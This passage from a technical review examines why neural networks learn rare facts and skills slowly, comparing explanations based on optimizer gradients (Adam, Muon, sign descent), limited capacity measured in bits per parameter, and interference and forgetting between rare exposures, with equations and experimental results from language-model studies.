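They saw something similar in a small, ordinary network that had to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. It learned the common task before the rare one. A network with separate parts for the two tasks didn't show this clear sequence, but for most data nobody knows in advance how to divide the network.

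The Resource model leaves out the individual parameters and treats them as a shared resource. Each skill receives a share in proportion to its gradient:

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

Here η sets the overall speed and N₀ stands for wasted resources, which go to no skill. Comparing the equations for any two skills shows that uᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same for both throughout training. If the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, and the network has learned 99% of the common skill, then u₁ = 0.01 and u₂ = 0.01^(0.1/0.9), or about 0.60. The network has by then learned about 40% of the rare skill, so the learning of the two skills overlaps considerably.

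The model also explains why the delay levels off at a factor of two. With no waste, adding the two equations shows that u₁ + u₂ falls at a constant rate, whatever the frequencies. If one skill is much more common, the network learns it in the first half of the time and the rare skill in the second half. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the two learning periods overlap more, and the rare skill takes only about 1.4 times as long as the common one to reach 99%.

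Waste makes learning time depend on frequency again, by adding a term proportional to N₀/pᵢ. With N₀ = 0.01, a skill that makes up 0.1% of the data takes about 46 times as long to learn as one that makes up the rest. In the simulations, N₀ rose with higher learning rates, noisier gradients and smaller batches. So even sign descent can be slow to learn very rare skills when training is noisy.

The Domino model is the extreme case with no waste and huge gaps between frequencies. The network learns one skill at a time and spends equally long on each, so it takes 100 times as long to finish the 100th skill as the first, instead of the 630 times that the quantization model predicts for s = 1.4. The Domino model also predicts that loss falls as a power law in training steps with exponent α, which is 0.4 here, instead of 0.29.

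Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.45 on sparse parity, which is closer to the Domino prediction. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different power laws and Adam settings. With the best-performing settings, the exponent tended to fall between the two predictions. The optimizer therefore probably explains part of the gap between the quantization model's prediction and the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured, and learning time needn't be proportional to 1/frequency.

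They trained GPT-2 Small with Adam to test whether extra weight could speed up a language model's training. Since each token's rarity was unknown, they weighted it by its loss instead. Weighting for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps gave the largest improvement, while weighting for longer helped less and could even slow training. High loss is only a rough guide to rarity, since some tokens have a high loss because they are unpredictable, and they suspect that the later weights mostly amplified this noise. The gain from early weighting still suggests that Adam leaves room for improvement.

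### Muon and rare facts

Sign descent and Adam treat each parameter separately, so they equalize skills only when the skills line up with individual parameters. Muon, a 2024 optimizer that can train language models about twice as fast as Adam, works on whole matrices of parameters. The running average of a matrix's gradient can be written as a sum of patterns at right angles to each other, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to one.

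*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Muon suits the way transformers store facts. Part of a transformer acts as a memory that turns a representation of a question, such as where the United Nations has its headquarters, into a representation of the answer. In a simple version of this memory, each fact corresponds to one pattern in a matrix, and the gradient is approximately the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by the frequency of its fact. For two facts with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, Muon replaces both multipliers with 1. It can do this even if the two patterns use the same parameters, a case in which sign descent has trouble.

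Their theorem compares the best-learned and worst-learned facts in a one-layer memory after a single update. It assumes that the facts' representations are at right angles to each other and that each fact is either common or rare. With 999 facts, where the most common fifth make up 80% of the data, a gradient descent step large enough to give the common facts a probability of 90% leaves the rare ones at about 0.2%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With Muon, the worst-learned fact also comes close to 90% when there are many facts, and the researchers prove that this balance continues over many steps. Sign descent learns all facts equally well for some representations, but for others its probability for the worst-learned fact approaches zero as the number of facts grows.

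The researchers then tested which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model on web text for 10,000 steps. Its validation loss was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only in the feed-forward layers and in the attention matrices that carry information between tokens gave 3.59, nearly the whole improvement. Earlier research had identified these parts as the main stores of facts. Using Muon only in the attention matrices that determine the attention weights gave 3.89.

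To test rare facts directly, they trained a model of the same size on questions about invented people, with frequencies that followed a power law. The most common class had 196,608 training questions, and the 16,384 rarest classes had six each. The table gives the share of questions for which the model produced the correct first token of the answer.

| Training questions per class | Optimizer | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
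|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | Muon | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 96 | Adam | 31% | 94% | 100% |
| 96 | SGD | 16% | 31% | 42% |
| 24 | Muon | 39% | 96% | 100% |
| 24 | Adam | 15% | 30% | 89% |
| 24 | SGD | 12% | 15% | 29% |
| 6 | Muon | 14% | 32% | 98% |
| 6 | Adam | 9% | 11% | 26% |
| 6 | SGD | 8% | 8% | 13% |

All three optimizers did well on the most common classes and differed mainly on the rare ones. When Muon trained only the parts that store facts, accuracy on the rarest classes still reached 95% after 10,000 steps, compared with 29% when Muon trained only the matrices that direct attention. Results were almost the same in a network with a different type of feed-forward layer. These results are strong evidence that the optimizer affects how well a model memorizes rare facts, but the task doesn't test whether it helps with rare skills that require more than recall.

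### Later work on Muon

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the main theoretical claim for a similar memory with many levels of frequency. The loss on each fact falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time) under gradient descent, as in the classifier of Kunstner and colleagues, while Muon reduces the loss on all facts at nearly the same exponential rate. When some training answers are wrong and the frequencies follow a power law, the removable part of the loss falls no faster than T^(−(1 − 1/s)) under gradient descent, where T is the number of steps. This is the same exponent as in the quantization model. With Muon, the removable loss falls approximately as T^(−2).

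Li and colleagues also compared Muon with sign descent in a simulation with 100 facts. Ordinary sign descent failed to learn the rare facts, and its loss oscillated. When they gave sign descent the coordinates in which each fact had its own parameter, it performed almost exactly like Muon, but those coordinates are unknown in practice. On an imbalanced version of MNIST, Muon was more accurate than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on the rarest group and about as accurate on the most common group. All the optimizers in that experiment used the same learning rate, so tuning might change the size of the gap.

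These theories require at least as many dimensions as facts, because otherwise the representations can't all be at right angles. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) identifies this requirement as a limitation of earlier work. The paper also finds Muon particularly effective when fact frequencies follow a heavy-tailed power law.

Muon's advantage may come only partly from learning rare material better. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compares optimizers on small transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. On held-out stories, Muon improved faster than SGD and Adam on both frequent and rare tokens.

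Much of the team behind the 2025 experiments has also proposed a different explanation. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two optimizers at points where their models had the same validation loss. The expected gain from following the gradient was similar, but Adam lost more of it to curvature. The curvature along Adam's updates was on average 1.76 times as high as along Muon's, although the updates were about the same size. In experiments with an artificial grammar, this difference grew as the frequency exponent rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. So imbalance increases Muon's advantage in this account too, but the measurements cover whole updates and don't show which skills benefit.

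An optimizer that strengthens weak signals can also strengthen noise, since a rare fact and a random error may each appear only a few times. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models trained with Muon on a mixture of clean and corrupted text began to memorize the corrupted sequences before they had fully learned the patterns in the clean text, and much earlier than models trained with AdamW or SGD.

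### How much of the lag remains

In the biography results, a better optimizer shortened the lag but didn't remove it. With Adam, classes with 96 questions reached 94% after 5,000 steps, and classes with 24 questions reached 89% after 10,000, so classes four times rarer took roughly twice as long to learn. With Muon, classes with 96 questions reached 85% after 2,000 steps, and classes with six reached 98% after 10,000. These classes were 16 times rarer and took about five times as long, though the accuracies don't match exactly. This delay is much less than proportional to rarity, but the theory predicts no delay.

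Batching may explain some of the difference. The theorem uses the exact gradient, which includes every fact at every step. In the experiment, a class with six questions out of about 1.7 million is missing from nearly every batch of ordinary size. An optimizer can amplify a weak gradient only while that gradient is present in the batch or in the running average.

The evidence for the gradient explanation is strongest for rare tokens and facts, where changing only the optimizer makes a large difference. For skills a network has to discover, such as parity, the evidence comes from fewer and smaller experiments. The explanation also works best when the network has enough parameters for everything in the data. When Liu and colleagues gave their Geometry model more skills than dimensions, the skills' directions could no longer all be at right angles to each other. Even with sign descent, the model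 never learned some of the skills, and on others it became worse than guessing.

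## The view that limited capacity goes to common skills first

The third explanation is that some networks don't have room for every skill. A rare skill hardly changes the average loss, so a network with limited capacity should fill that capacity with common skills and leave out any that are too rare to justify the space they need, however long it trains. If small gradients were the only obstacle, the network would eventually learn the rare skills too.

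*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reported early signs of such competition in BERT, a language model from 2018. When BERT learned artificial facts, it recalled about 80% of those that appeared 100 times and almost none that appeared fewer than 15 times. In another test, most facts followed a pattern in which all members of a group shared an attribute, but a few facts were exceptions. When each fact appeared once, BERT learned all the regular facts and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, BERT learned all of them, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90%.

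To tell whether a model has run out of room, one has to know how much it can hold.

### Measuring storage in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with synthetic biographies. A program invents people, picks each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and puts these facts into template sentences. Because the choices are random, a model can't work out one fact from another and has to store each one. The amount of information can also be calculated exactly. One university out of 300 takes 8.2 bits, and all the facts about one person, not counting the name, take 47.6 bits.

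The model's loss on these words shows how much it has stored. A model that has stored nothing about a person gives the right university a probability of 1/300. If training raises that probability to 1/2, the model has stored 7.2 of the 8.2 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After training on each person's facts about 1,000 times, the models closest to capacity stored about 2 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference, and no model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. To learn a dataset almost perfectly, a model needed about one parameter for every 1.8 bits. The facts about a million people, including their names, amount to about 55 million bits, so roughly 30 million parameters are enough to learn them almost perfectly.

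After only 100 exposures to each fact, the models held about 1 bit per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li suggest is also the rate at which models store rare knowledge. But every person in that dataset appeared equally often, so no common facts were competing for the space, and the shortfall reflects too little training.

Other experiments have given somewhat higher figures, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) calculates the theoretical limit for a very simple kind of memory, a single matrix that turns d-dimensional representations of questions into answers. It can hold p facts as long as p log p is below d²/2. With d = 1,000, the matrix has a million parameters and can hold about 46,500 facts, or 0.7 bits per parameter.

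### Biographies mixed with web text

These measurements came from models trained only on biographies. Gu and colleagues instead mixed synthetic biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture.

When a model trains on biographies alone, the amount it stores grows smoothly with its size. But in the mixture, at a fixed mixing ratio, models below a critical size recalled almost none of the biographies, and models above it recalled most of them. When the researchers fixed the model size and varied the ratio, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical ratio and then climbed steeply. Larger models had lower critical ratios.

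Too little training could also explain the result, so Gu and colleagues extended some of the runs. At a ratio of 0.2, they trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, so it saw each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero, although Allen-Zhu and Li needed only a third as many exposures to fill their models.

The model also had enough capacity to store all the biographies. There were 320,000 of them with about 46 bits of attributes each, or 15 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 140 million bits, roughly nine times as much. So if limited capacity was the reason it didn't learn the biographies, the web text must have been a better use of the space.

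Small gradients also don't easily explain why, at low ratios, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew faster than exponentially in 1/r. With exponential growth, if lowering the ratio from 1/2 to 1/3 doubles the training time, lowering it to 1/4 doubles it again. The measured time rose more steeply than that. A strict capacity limit would make the training time infinite below the critical ratio, so one would expect it to rise this steeply as the ratio approaches that point.

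Facts about invented people are an extreme case because a model can only memorize them, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test with a skill, calculating the slope of the line through two given points. They mixed worked examples into web text and again found an abrupt change as the proportion of examples rose. This is only one arithmetic task, but the result suggests that the jumps aren't limited to memorization.

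### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues compare training to the knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with the most valuable combination of items. In training, the items are pieces of knowledge. Each takes up some number of bits, and its value is how much it lowers the average loss.

Suppose a model has 46 bits of capacity left. It could store one person's attributes, which would reduce its loss by 46 bits every time that person came up. If the person comes up once in a billion tokens, that saves 46 bits per billion tokens. If using the capacity to predict web text slightly better would save, say, 100 bits per billion tokens, the web text is the better choice. If the person came up three times as often, storing the attributes would save 138 bits per billion tokens and would be the better choice.

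The general argument compares marginal values, meaning what one more bit of capacity is worth in each use. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as

L(M) = L∞ + A M^(−α)

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove and A is a constant. One more bit then lowers this loss by about αA M^(−(α+1)). Since web text makes up only 1 − r of the tokens, the average loss falls by 1 − r times that amount.

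Now take a fact that needs H bits and appears with frequency f, counted per training token. Storing it saves H bits at each appearance, so it lowers the average loss by fH. Per bit of space, that is f. The size of the fact cancels out, because a larger fact costs more to store and saves proportionally more. The best possible model therefore stores the fact only if

f > (1 − r) αA M^(−(α+1))

If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, the threshold frequency is proportional to model size to the power −(α + 1). Raising the mixing ratio makes each biography more frequent and also lowers the threshold a little. Dropping some biographies while keeping the ratio fixed also makes the others more frequent, and Gu and colleagues base one of their proposed remedies on this.

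All the biographies in the main experiments were equally common, so they cross the threshold together. Once a model reaches the critical size, each additional bit of capacity is more useful for storing biographies than for modeling web text, until the model has stored all the biographies. Storing 320,000 biographies takes 15 million bits, or about 7 million parameters. If the critical size is near 70 million parameters, the ideal model needs to grow by only about a tenth to go from recalling none of the biographies to recalling all of them.

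The argument can also be tested numerically. Gu and colleagues estimated α = 0.283 for web text, so the threshold should fall with an exponent of 1.283, making it about 19 times lower for a model ten times larger. When they measured the threshold in models of different sizes, using biographies with a range of frequencies, the exponent was 1.152, which makes it about 14 times lower. The difference grows with scale, and for a model 100 times larger the two exponents give factors of about 370 and 200. The prediction is still fairly close, given that it uses only the loss on web text, and Gu and colleagues used the relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from the obscure facts those models recall.

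The quantization model gives the same exponent, since its s equals α + 1, but only if skill frequencies follow a power law. Gu and colleagues assume nothing about the skills in web text and use only the measured fall in loss on that text. The match between 1.152 and 1.283 is evidence for both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

Even when the only goal is low average loss, a model can do better by memorizing rare examples than by leaving them out, provided those examples together make up a large share of the data and the model has spare capacity. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) recounts Feldman's 2020 result that near-optimal prediction on long-tailed data can require a model to memorize labels it has rarely seen.

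### Trained networks are not ideal learners

The knapsack argument describes the best model of a given capacity, but gradient descent may not find that model. An ideal learner with more facts than it can hold would store the most common ones perfectly and use all its space. But *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) found that whenever the facts in the training data contained more information than a model could hold, the trained model recalled fewer facts than its capacity allowed. The shortfall was larger when the frequencies of the facts were skewed, for example by a power law, as they are in the data the argument is meant to explain.

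In 2023, Cabannes and colleagues found a similar result for a simpler system, a matrix memory that learns facts whose frequencies follow a power law. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes its error as having two parts. One falls with the number of examples T as T^(−(1 − 1/s)), the exponent familiar from gradient descent. The other falls with the dimension d, and its exponent depends on how strongly the learning algorithm stores common facts relative to rare ones, so two memories of the same size can store different numbers of rare facts.

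Slow learning can also look like limited capacity. In an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, only an eighth of the training tokens came from the biographies they tested. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. After 100 exposures to each tested person, the models had stored about one-twentieth as much about these people as models trained without junk.

Most of the damage in this experiment must have come from slower learning. The junk can't have used up the missing capacity, because in one run each junk person appeared only 0.2 times on average and the models learned almost nothing about them. When the models saw each useful biography 1,000 times instead of 100, storage recovered to roughly 0.8 bits per parameter. Putting a special token in front of each useful biography cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one without adding any capacity. Junk that repeated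 the same 1,000 people did no harm.

The results of Gu and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because their model failed even after 3,000 exposures. The two experiments may differ because the biographies competed with different material. A model gains nothing useful from storing random facts about people who appear once or never, whereas web text contains far more useful patterns than a 70-million-parameter model can hold. If capacity matters, competition from web text should last and competition from random facts should fade with training, which is roughly what the two experiments found.

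They don't rule out other causes. Updates on web text might erase what the model learns about a person before that person comes up again. Huang and colleagues' explanation combines such erasure with a ranking of features by their usefulness.

### Why the jumps may be hard to see in ordinary data

Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary text is much more varied than their biographies, which may make the jumps less abrupt. Some facts appear in ordinary text more often than others. If every fact has its own frequency, each crosses the threshold at a different model size, so a benchmark that averages over many facts could improve steadily even if the model learned each fact either completely or not at all.

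A network can also give a skill only part of the capacity it could use. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues had earlier worked out the marginal-value rule for features in a small network, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). They measured a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, from 0 to 1. To minimize the loss, the network should divide capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. For a few important features, extra capacity is worth more than this all the way up to a full dimension, so each gets one. For others, it is worth less even when they have none, so the network should ignore them. The features in between share dimensions.

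Whether a network should represent some features only partly depends on the returns to capacity. If each additional bit of capacity is worth more than the last, the network should represent a feature fully or not at all. If returns diminish, sharing dimensions among features can be best. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, returns diminish when features have high kurtosis, meaning they are near zero most of the time and occasionally very strong. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, features do not share dimensions. At a kurtosis of 9, a feature starts to get some capacity at a quarter of the importance it would need for a full dimension.

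Rarely active features tend to have high kurtosis, so they may often get partial capacity. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model of allocation. In its solution, the most important features are well separated from the others, and less important ones are still partly represented. A network that shares its capacity this way would perform rare skills poorly rather than lack them entirely.

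### Skills that are rules

The calculation for facts works because the facts are random, so each bit a model stores about a person saves exactly one bit whenever that person comes up. For a rule such as the slope formula, the ratio of bits saved to bits stored is not fixed. If a rule takes c bits to store, saves b bits per use, and is used with frequency f, its value per bit of storage is fb/c. A procedure that takes 10,000 bits and saves 10 bits per use would have to be used 1,000 times as often as a fact to be equally worth storing.

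A rule can be used far more often than a single fact. The slope formula works for every pair of points, while a birth date helps with only one person, so limited capacity may favor rules. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Barron and White in which models with limited capacity learned rules at the expense of memorizing facts, and larger models stored more facts and relied less on rules. A rare rule that takes little capacity to store can be a better use of space than a more common set of arbitrary facts, so frequency alone doesn't determine what a full model leaves out.

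The argument is hard to test beyond facts because nobody knows the size in bits of most skills. Gu and colleagues observed the jump for slope calculation, but they had no independent measure of how much capacity the procedure takes.

### Whether large models run out of room

Capacity can limit only models that come close to filling it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that whether a model does so depends on how much data it trains on relative to its size. Reaching a given loss with the least compute takes only 7 to 20 training tokens per parameter, but developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a smaller one for much longer, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. In one of the paper's examples, a 6-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens couldn't afterwards reach a low loss on its original data and on new data at the same time.

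Estimates of how much large models can store differ widely. By the 2-bit rule, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates cover different collections of facts and assume different amounts of training. In the biography experiments, increasing exposures from 100 to 1,000 doubled what a model could store, so the difference in training might explain a small part of the gap.

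## The view that common tasks overwrite what was learned about rare ones

The fourth explanation is interference, in which updates for common tasks undo what a network learned from one example of a rare task before the next arrives. Researchers have studied this kind of forgetting, called catastrophic interference, since the 1980s, usually in networks that train on one task and then another. Huang and colleagues argue that it also happens when a network trains on a mixture of tasks, and that larger models learn more rare tasks partly because they forget less between examples.

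### Ranking features by utility

The theory uses artificial tasks that are simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and a feature is a particular weighted sum of those numbers. Each task requires the network to output a set of features, and no two tasks share a feature. Features differ in strength, which is how much the task's loss rises if the network misses them.

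The network has an encoder, which all the tasks share, and a separate decoder for each task. The encoder compresses the input to N numbers, where N is the network's width, and each decoder computes its task's answer from those numbers. The tasks compete for the encoder because it can keep only N features in total.

Dropping a feature raises the loss on its task by the feature's strength, and the average loss weights each task by its frequency. Dropping feature j of task k therefore raises the average loss by

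uₖⱼ = pₖ λₖⱼ

where pₖ is the task's frequency and λₖⱼ is the feature's strength. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. The encoder with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utilities.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature with strength 1.

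| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, first feature | 0.950 |
| 2 | common task, second feature | 0.238 |
| 3 | common task, third feature | 0.106 |
| 4 | common task, fourth feature | 0.059 |
| 5 | rare task, only feature | 0.050 |
| 6 | common task, fifth feature | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 keeps four common features and learns nothing about the rare task. If it swapped the fourth common feature for the rare one, the loss on the rare task would fall from 1 to 0 and the loss on the common task would rise by only 1/16, but the average loss would still rise by about 0.009. The network keeps the rare feature only when its width is at least 5. If the rare task made up 1% of the data, the width would have to be at least 10.

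This order depends on a task's complexity as well as its frequency. In this theory, a task is complex if the strengths of its features fall off slowly, so that it needs many of them. In one experiment, the rarest of 32 tasks was also the most complex, and the networks learned its third feature before some of the weaker features of more common tasks. Utilities still predicted the losses well.

The cleanest test used 32 tasks, each with a single feature of equal strength. In this setup, a network of width N should learn only the N most common tasks, and the trained networks did almost exactly that.

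So far this is the argument about limited capacity, with features in place of bits. It describes the state the network should reach by the end of training, but not how the network changes along the way, which is the subject of the argument about overwriting.

### How common updates undo rare ones

Huang and colleagues first show that common tasks stop moving the encoder once the network has fitted them. If G is the combined gradient of the common tasks, its size obeys

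‖G‖ ≤ 2 √(u₁ δ)

where u₁ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the residual, the total utility of the common features that the encoder hasn't captured. Cutting the residual to a quarter halves the limit. A wider encoder can capture more common features and so reach a smaller residual. In the example, the best encoder for the common task alone leaves a residual of 0.21 at width 4 and 0.046 at width 20, which lowers the limit from 0.89 to 0.42.

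This is only an upper limit. A narrow network that has settled on the best common features also has an average common-task gradient of zero, no matter how many features it lacks. Narrow and wide networks differ in what happens after a rare example pushes the encoder away from that solution.

Suppose the encoder holds the N best common features, and a rare example tilts the weakest of them by an angle θ toward the rare feature. The average loss then changes by

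ΔL = (u_N − u_r) sin²θ

where u_N is the utility of the weakest common feature in the encoder and u_r is the utility of the rare one. At width 4 the difference is 0.059 − 0.050, which is positive, so later updates push the encoder back. At width 5 it is 0.038 − 0.050, which is negative, so later updates increase the tilt until the rare feature has replaced the common one. A rare feature therefore lasts only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the network would otherwise keep.

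An even smaller example shows how fast common examples can undo progress on a rare task. A single neuron can align with either a common task or a rare one, and it starts close to the common one. Each common example multiplies its tilt toward the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, about 82% of the tilt remains after 10 common examples and 13% after 100. A rare example multiplies the tilt by about 1 + 2η. If one example in ten is rare, each cycle of one rare and nine common examples multiplies the tilt by about 0.85, so the neuron makes no lasting progress on the rare task. In a simulation with two neurons, each neuron specialized in a different task.

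On this view, the rare example does change the network, but the change then fades. In the competition that Liu and colleagues describe, by contrast, a common skill determines the direction of the updates and the rare skill hardly affects them.

### Lengthening the gaps between exposures

If a narrow network fails to learn a rare task, the cause could be too little capacity, too few examples or forgetting. To separate forgetting from the other two, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of rare examples fixed and changed only their spacing. They withheld the rare task for a number of steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch. For a task that makes up about 0.06% of the data, a batch of 512 would contain about 20 rare examples if they appeared every 64 steps, or about 390 if they appeared every 1,280 steps.

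If only rarity and capacity mattered, the gap should have no effect, because the network sees the same number of rare examples in both cases and the best encoder of a given width is also the same.

In narrow networks, the rare task's features appeared in the encoder after each injection and faded almost completely before the next. Wide networks kept enough of these features for later injections to build on. By the end of training, longer gaps between injections had left less of the rare task in the encoder at every width, but the effect was much stronger in narrow networks. Gap length barely affected the common tasks.

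Longer gaps between injections, however, mean fewer updates from rare examples as well as more time to forget, so some of the difference at the end of training could arise without any forgetting. A batch with 390 rare examples produces a single update, and the optimizer in these experiments (AdamW, with a cap on the size of the gradient) doesn't make that update 20 times as large as one from a batch with 20. The measurements between injections are more direct evidence of forgetting because they show the rare features fading.

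### The OLMo experiments

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixing in synthetic comparison and modular-addition tasks at frequencies from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, a model sees only about 5,000 task examples in 50,000 steps. In both tasks, 100 chosen tokens stand for the numbers from 0 to 99. Given two of these tokens, the model has to predict a label for whether the first number is smaller in the comparison task. In modular addition, it has to predict the token for their sum, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. The models were trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the other half, so memorizing the training pairs wasn't enough.

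Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did, and were accurate on new pairs as well as training pairs. Only the larger models learned modular addition, and only when it was fairly common.

The researchers also compared models at points where they predicted ordinary text equally well. When the comparison task appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it at these points, so the larger models were ahead only because they learned everything faster. Faster learning doesn't explain the difference at one example per batch, where the loss of the smaller models leveled off, one model after another, while the larger models kept improving.

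The spacing of examples mattered here too. The researchers gave the models one comparison example in every batch, or ten every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but with long gaps the models ended with a higher loss on the task.

Next, they looked for the features the models used. Models that had learned the comparison task arranged the 100 tokens in numerical order along a single direction in the first layer. When the researchers replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the answer changed as expected in 96% of cases, which shows that the model relied on this ordering. For modular addition, they looked for wave patterns that repeat around the cycle of 100 numbers, because earlier research had found that networks use such patterns to add. These features developed faster in larger models and in models trained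 on the task more often.

Finally, the researchers measured interference between ordinary text and the comparison task. They took the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients and worked out which change to them would most improve the task. They then compared the direction of that change with the gradient from ordinary text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

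The similarity averaged 0.00008 (± 0.02) in the billion-parameter model, so ordinary text hardly moved these neurons in the direction that matters for the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 (± 0.09). In batches with injected examples, the gradient of the whole batch had a similarity of 0.08 in the billion-parameter model and 0.04 in a 300-million-parameter model.

The gradient evidence is weaker than the rest. The average similarity of 0.10 is positive, which means that updates on ordinary text also help the task slightly on average, so it doesn't show that ordinary text erases what was learned about the task. The large variation from batch to batch could still disturb what the small model had learned, but that damage would be random, while the theory predicts a steady pull back toward the common tasks. The measurements also cover only one task and three model sizes.

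Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test models larger than 4 billion parameters, models trained for much longer than usual, or more extreme frequencies. They present their account as a complement to explanations based on what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data. They varied only frequency in the language models because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. Those runs ended after about 50,000 steps, so the evidence that small models never learn the rare tasks comes mainly from the artificial regression tasks.

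### How quickly language models forget

The theory depends on how much of the update from a rare example remains when the next one appears. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured this for facts. The researchers resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either verbatim or paraphrased. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

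The model gave the key phrases a higher probability immediately after each exposure, and the probability then declined until the next one. Some of the gain remained when the passage returned, so the gains from repeated exposures added up. In the 7-billion-parameter model, each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure removed between 14% and 26% of the gain. Passages repeated word for word produced a larger immediate gain than reworded ones, but the model usually forgot them faster.

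Chang and colleagues extended these lines to estimate that the 7-billion-parameter model would lose the whole gain after 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. They call this interval the "learnability threshold" and propose that if a fact returns less often, the model never accumulates enough to recall it, however long training lasts. For models partway through pretraining, the estimated threshold was 13 to 52 billion tokens with 1 billion parameters and 87 to 760 billion tokens with 7 billion. This fits the idea that larger models retain more, although the smaller model normally trains with a higher learning rate, which could also speed up forgetting. Batches one-sixteenth of the usual size made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter.

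The threshold is extrapolated from the 1,500 steps after the last injection. Those steps cover about 6 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the shortest estimate for the larger model. Chang and colleagues note that the real threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies between types of facts.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues later tracked forgetting for longer in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with thousands of extra documents inserted. They flipped a coin to choose which document in each matched pair to insert, and used the officially released model, trained on otherwise identical data, as a control. After a single exposure to a document, the model kept 68% of the peak effect 1,000 to 2,000 updates later, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.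 The true shares are lower, because the first measurement came about 500 updates after the exposure on average, when some of the effect had already faded.

Forgetting was therefore substantial, but it slowed over time. If the effect had continued to shrink at the rate implied by the first figure, only about 3% would have remained after 14,000 updates. The falling learning rate in this stage of training probably preserved some of the effect. *FOREVER* (2026) also reports that language models learning a series of tasks forget about seven times faster early on than later. The single-neuron example, where each common update removes the same fraction of what is left, probably exaggerates how completely a model forgets over long gaps.

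Banaei and colleagues also found that the effect grew in proportion to the number of exposures. Thirty-two copies of a scientific paper had about 31 times the effect of one copy, and there was no sign that a minimum number of exposures was needed before their effects added up. This is evidence against a sharp threshold, at least for a billion-parameter model and gaps between exposures within a 50-billion-token run. However, the study measured the probability of the document's own text, which can rise slightly without the model being able to recall a fact or having learned a skill.

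Training on other material can help as well as erase. The model trained on the inserted documents also assigned higher probability than the other model to scientific papers that neither had seen. This gain was nearly twice the effect of including a paper itself, and it probably came mostly from the other papers in the mixture. Such help can't occur in the regression tasks of Huang and colleagues, which were designed so that no two share a feature.

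### A ceiling instead of a threshold

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, show how steady forgetting can leave a rare pattern partly learned. In their simplest model, each exposure closes a fraction η of the gap between a pattern's current strength and its full strength, and every training step removes a fraction d of what the network has stored. If the pattern appears with frequency p and d is small, its average strength settles at approximately

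ηp / (ηp + d)

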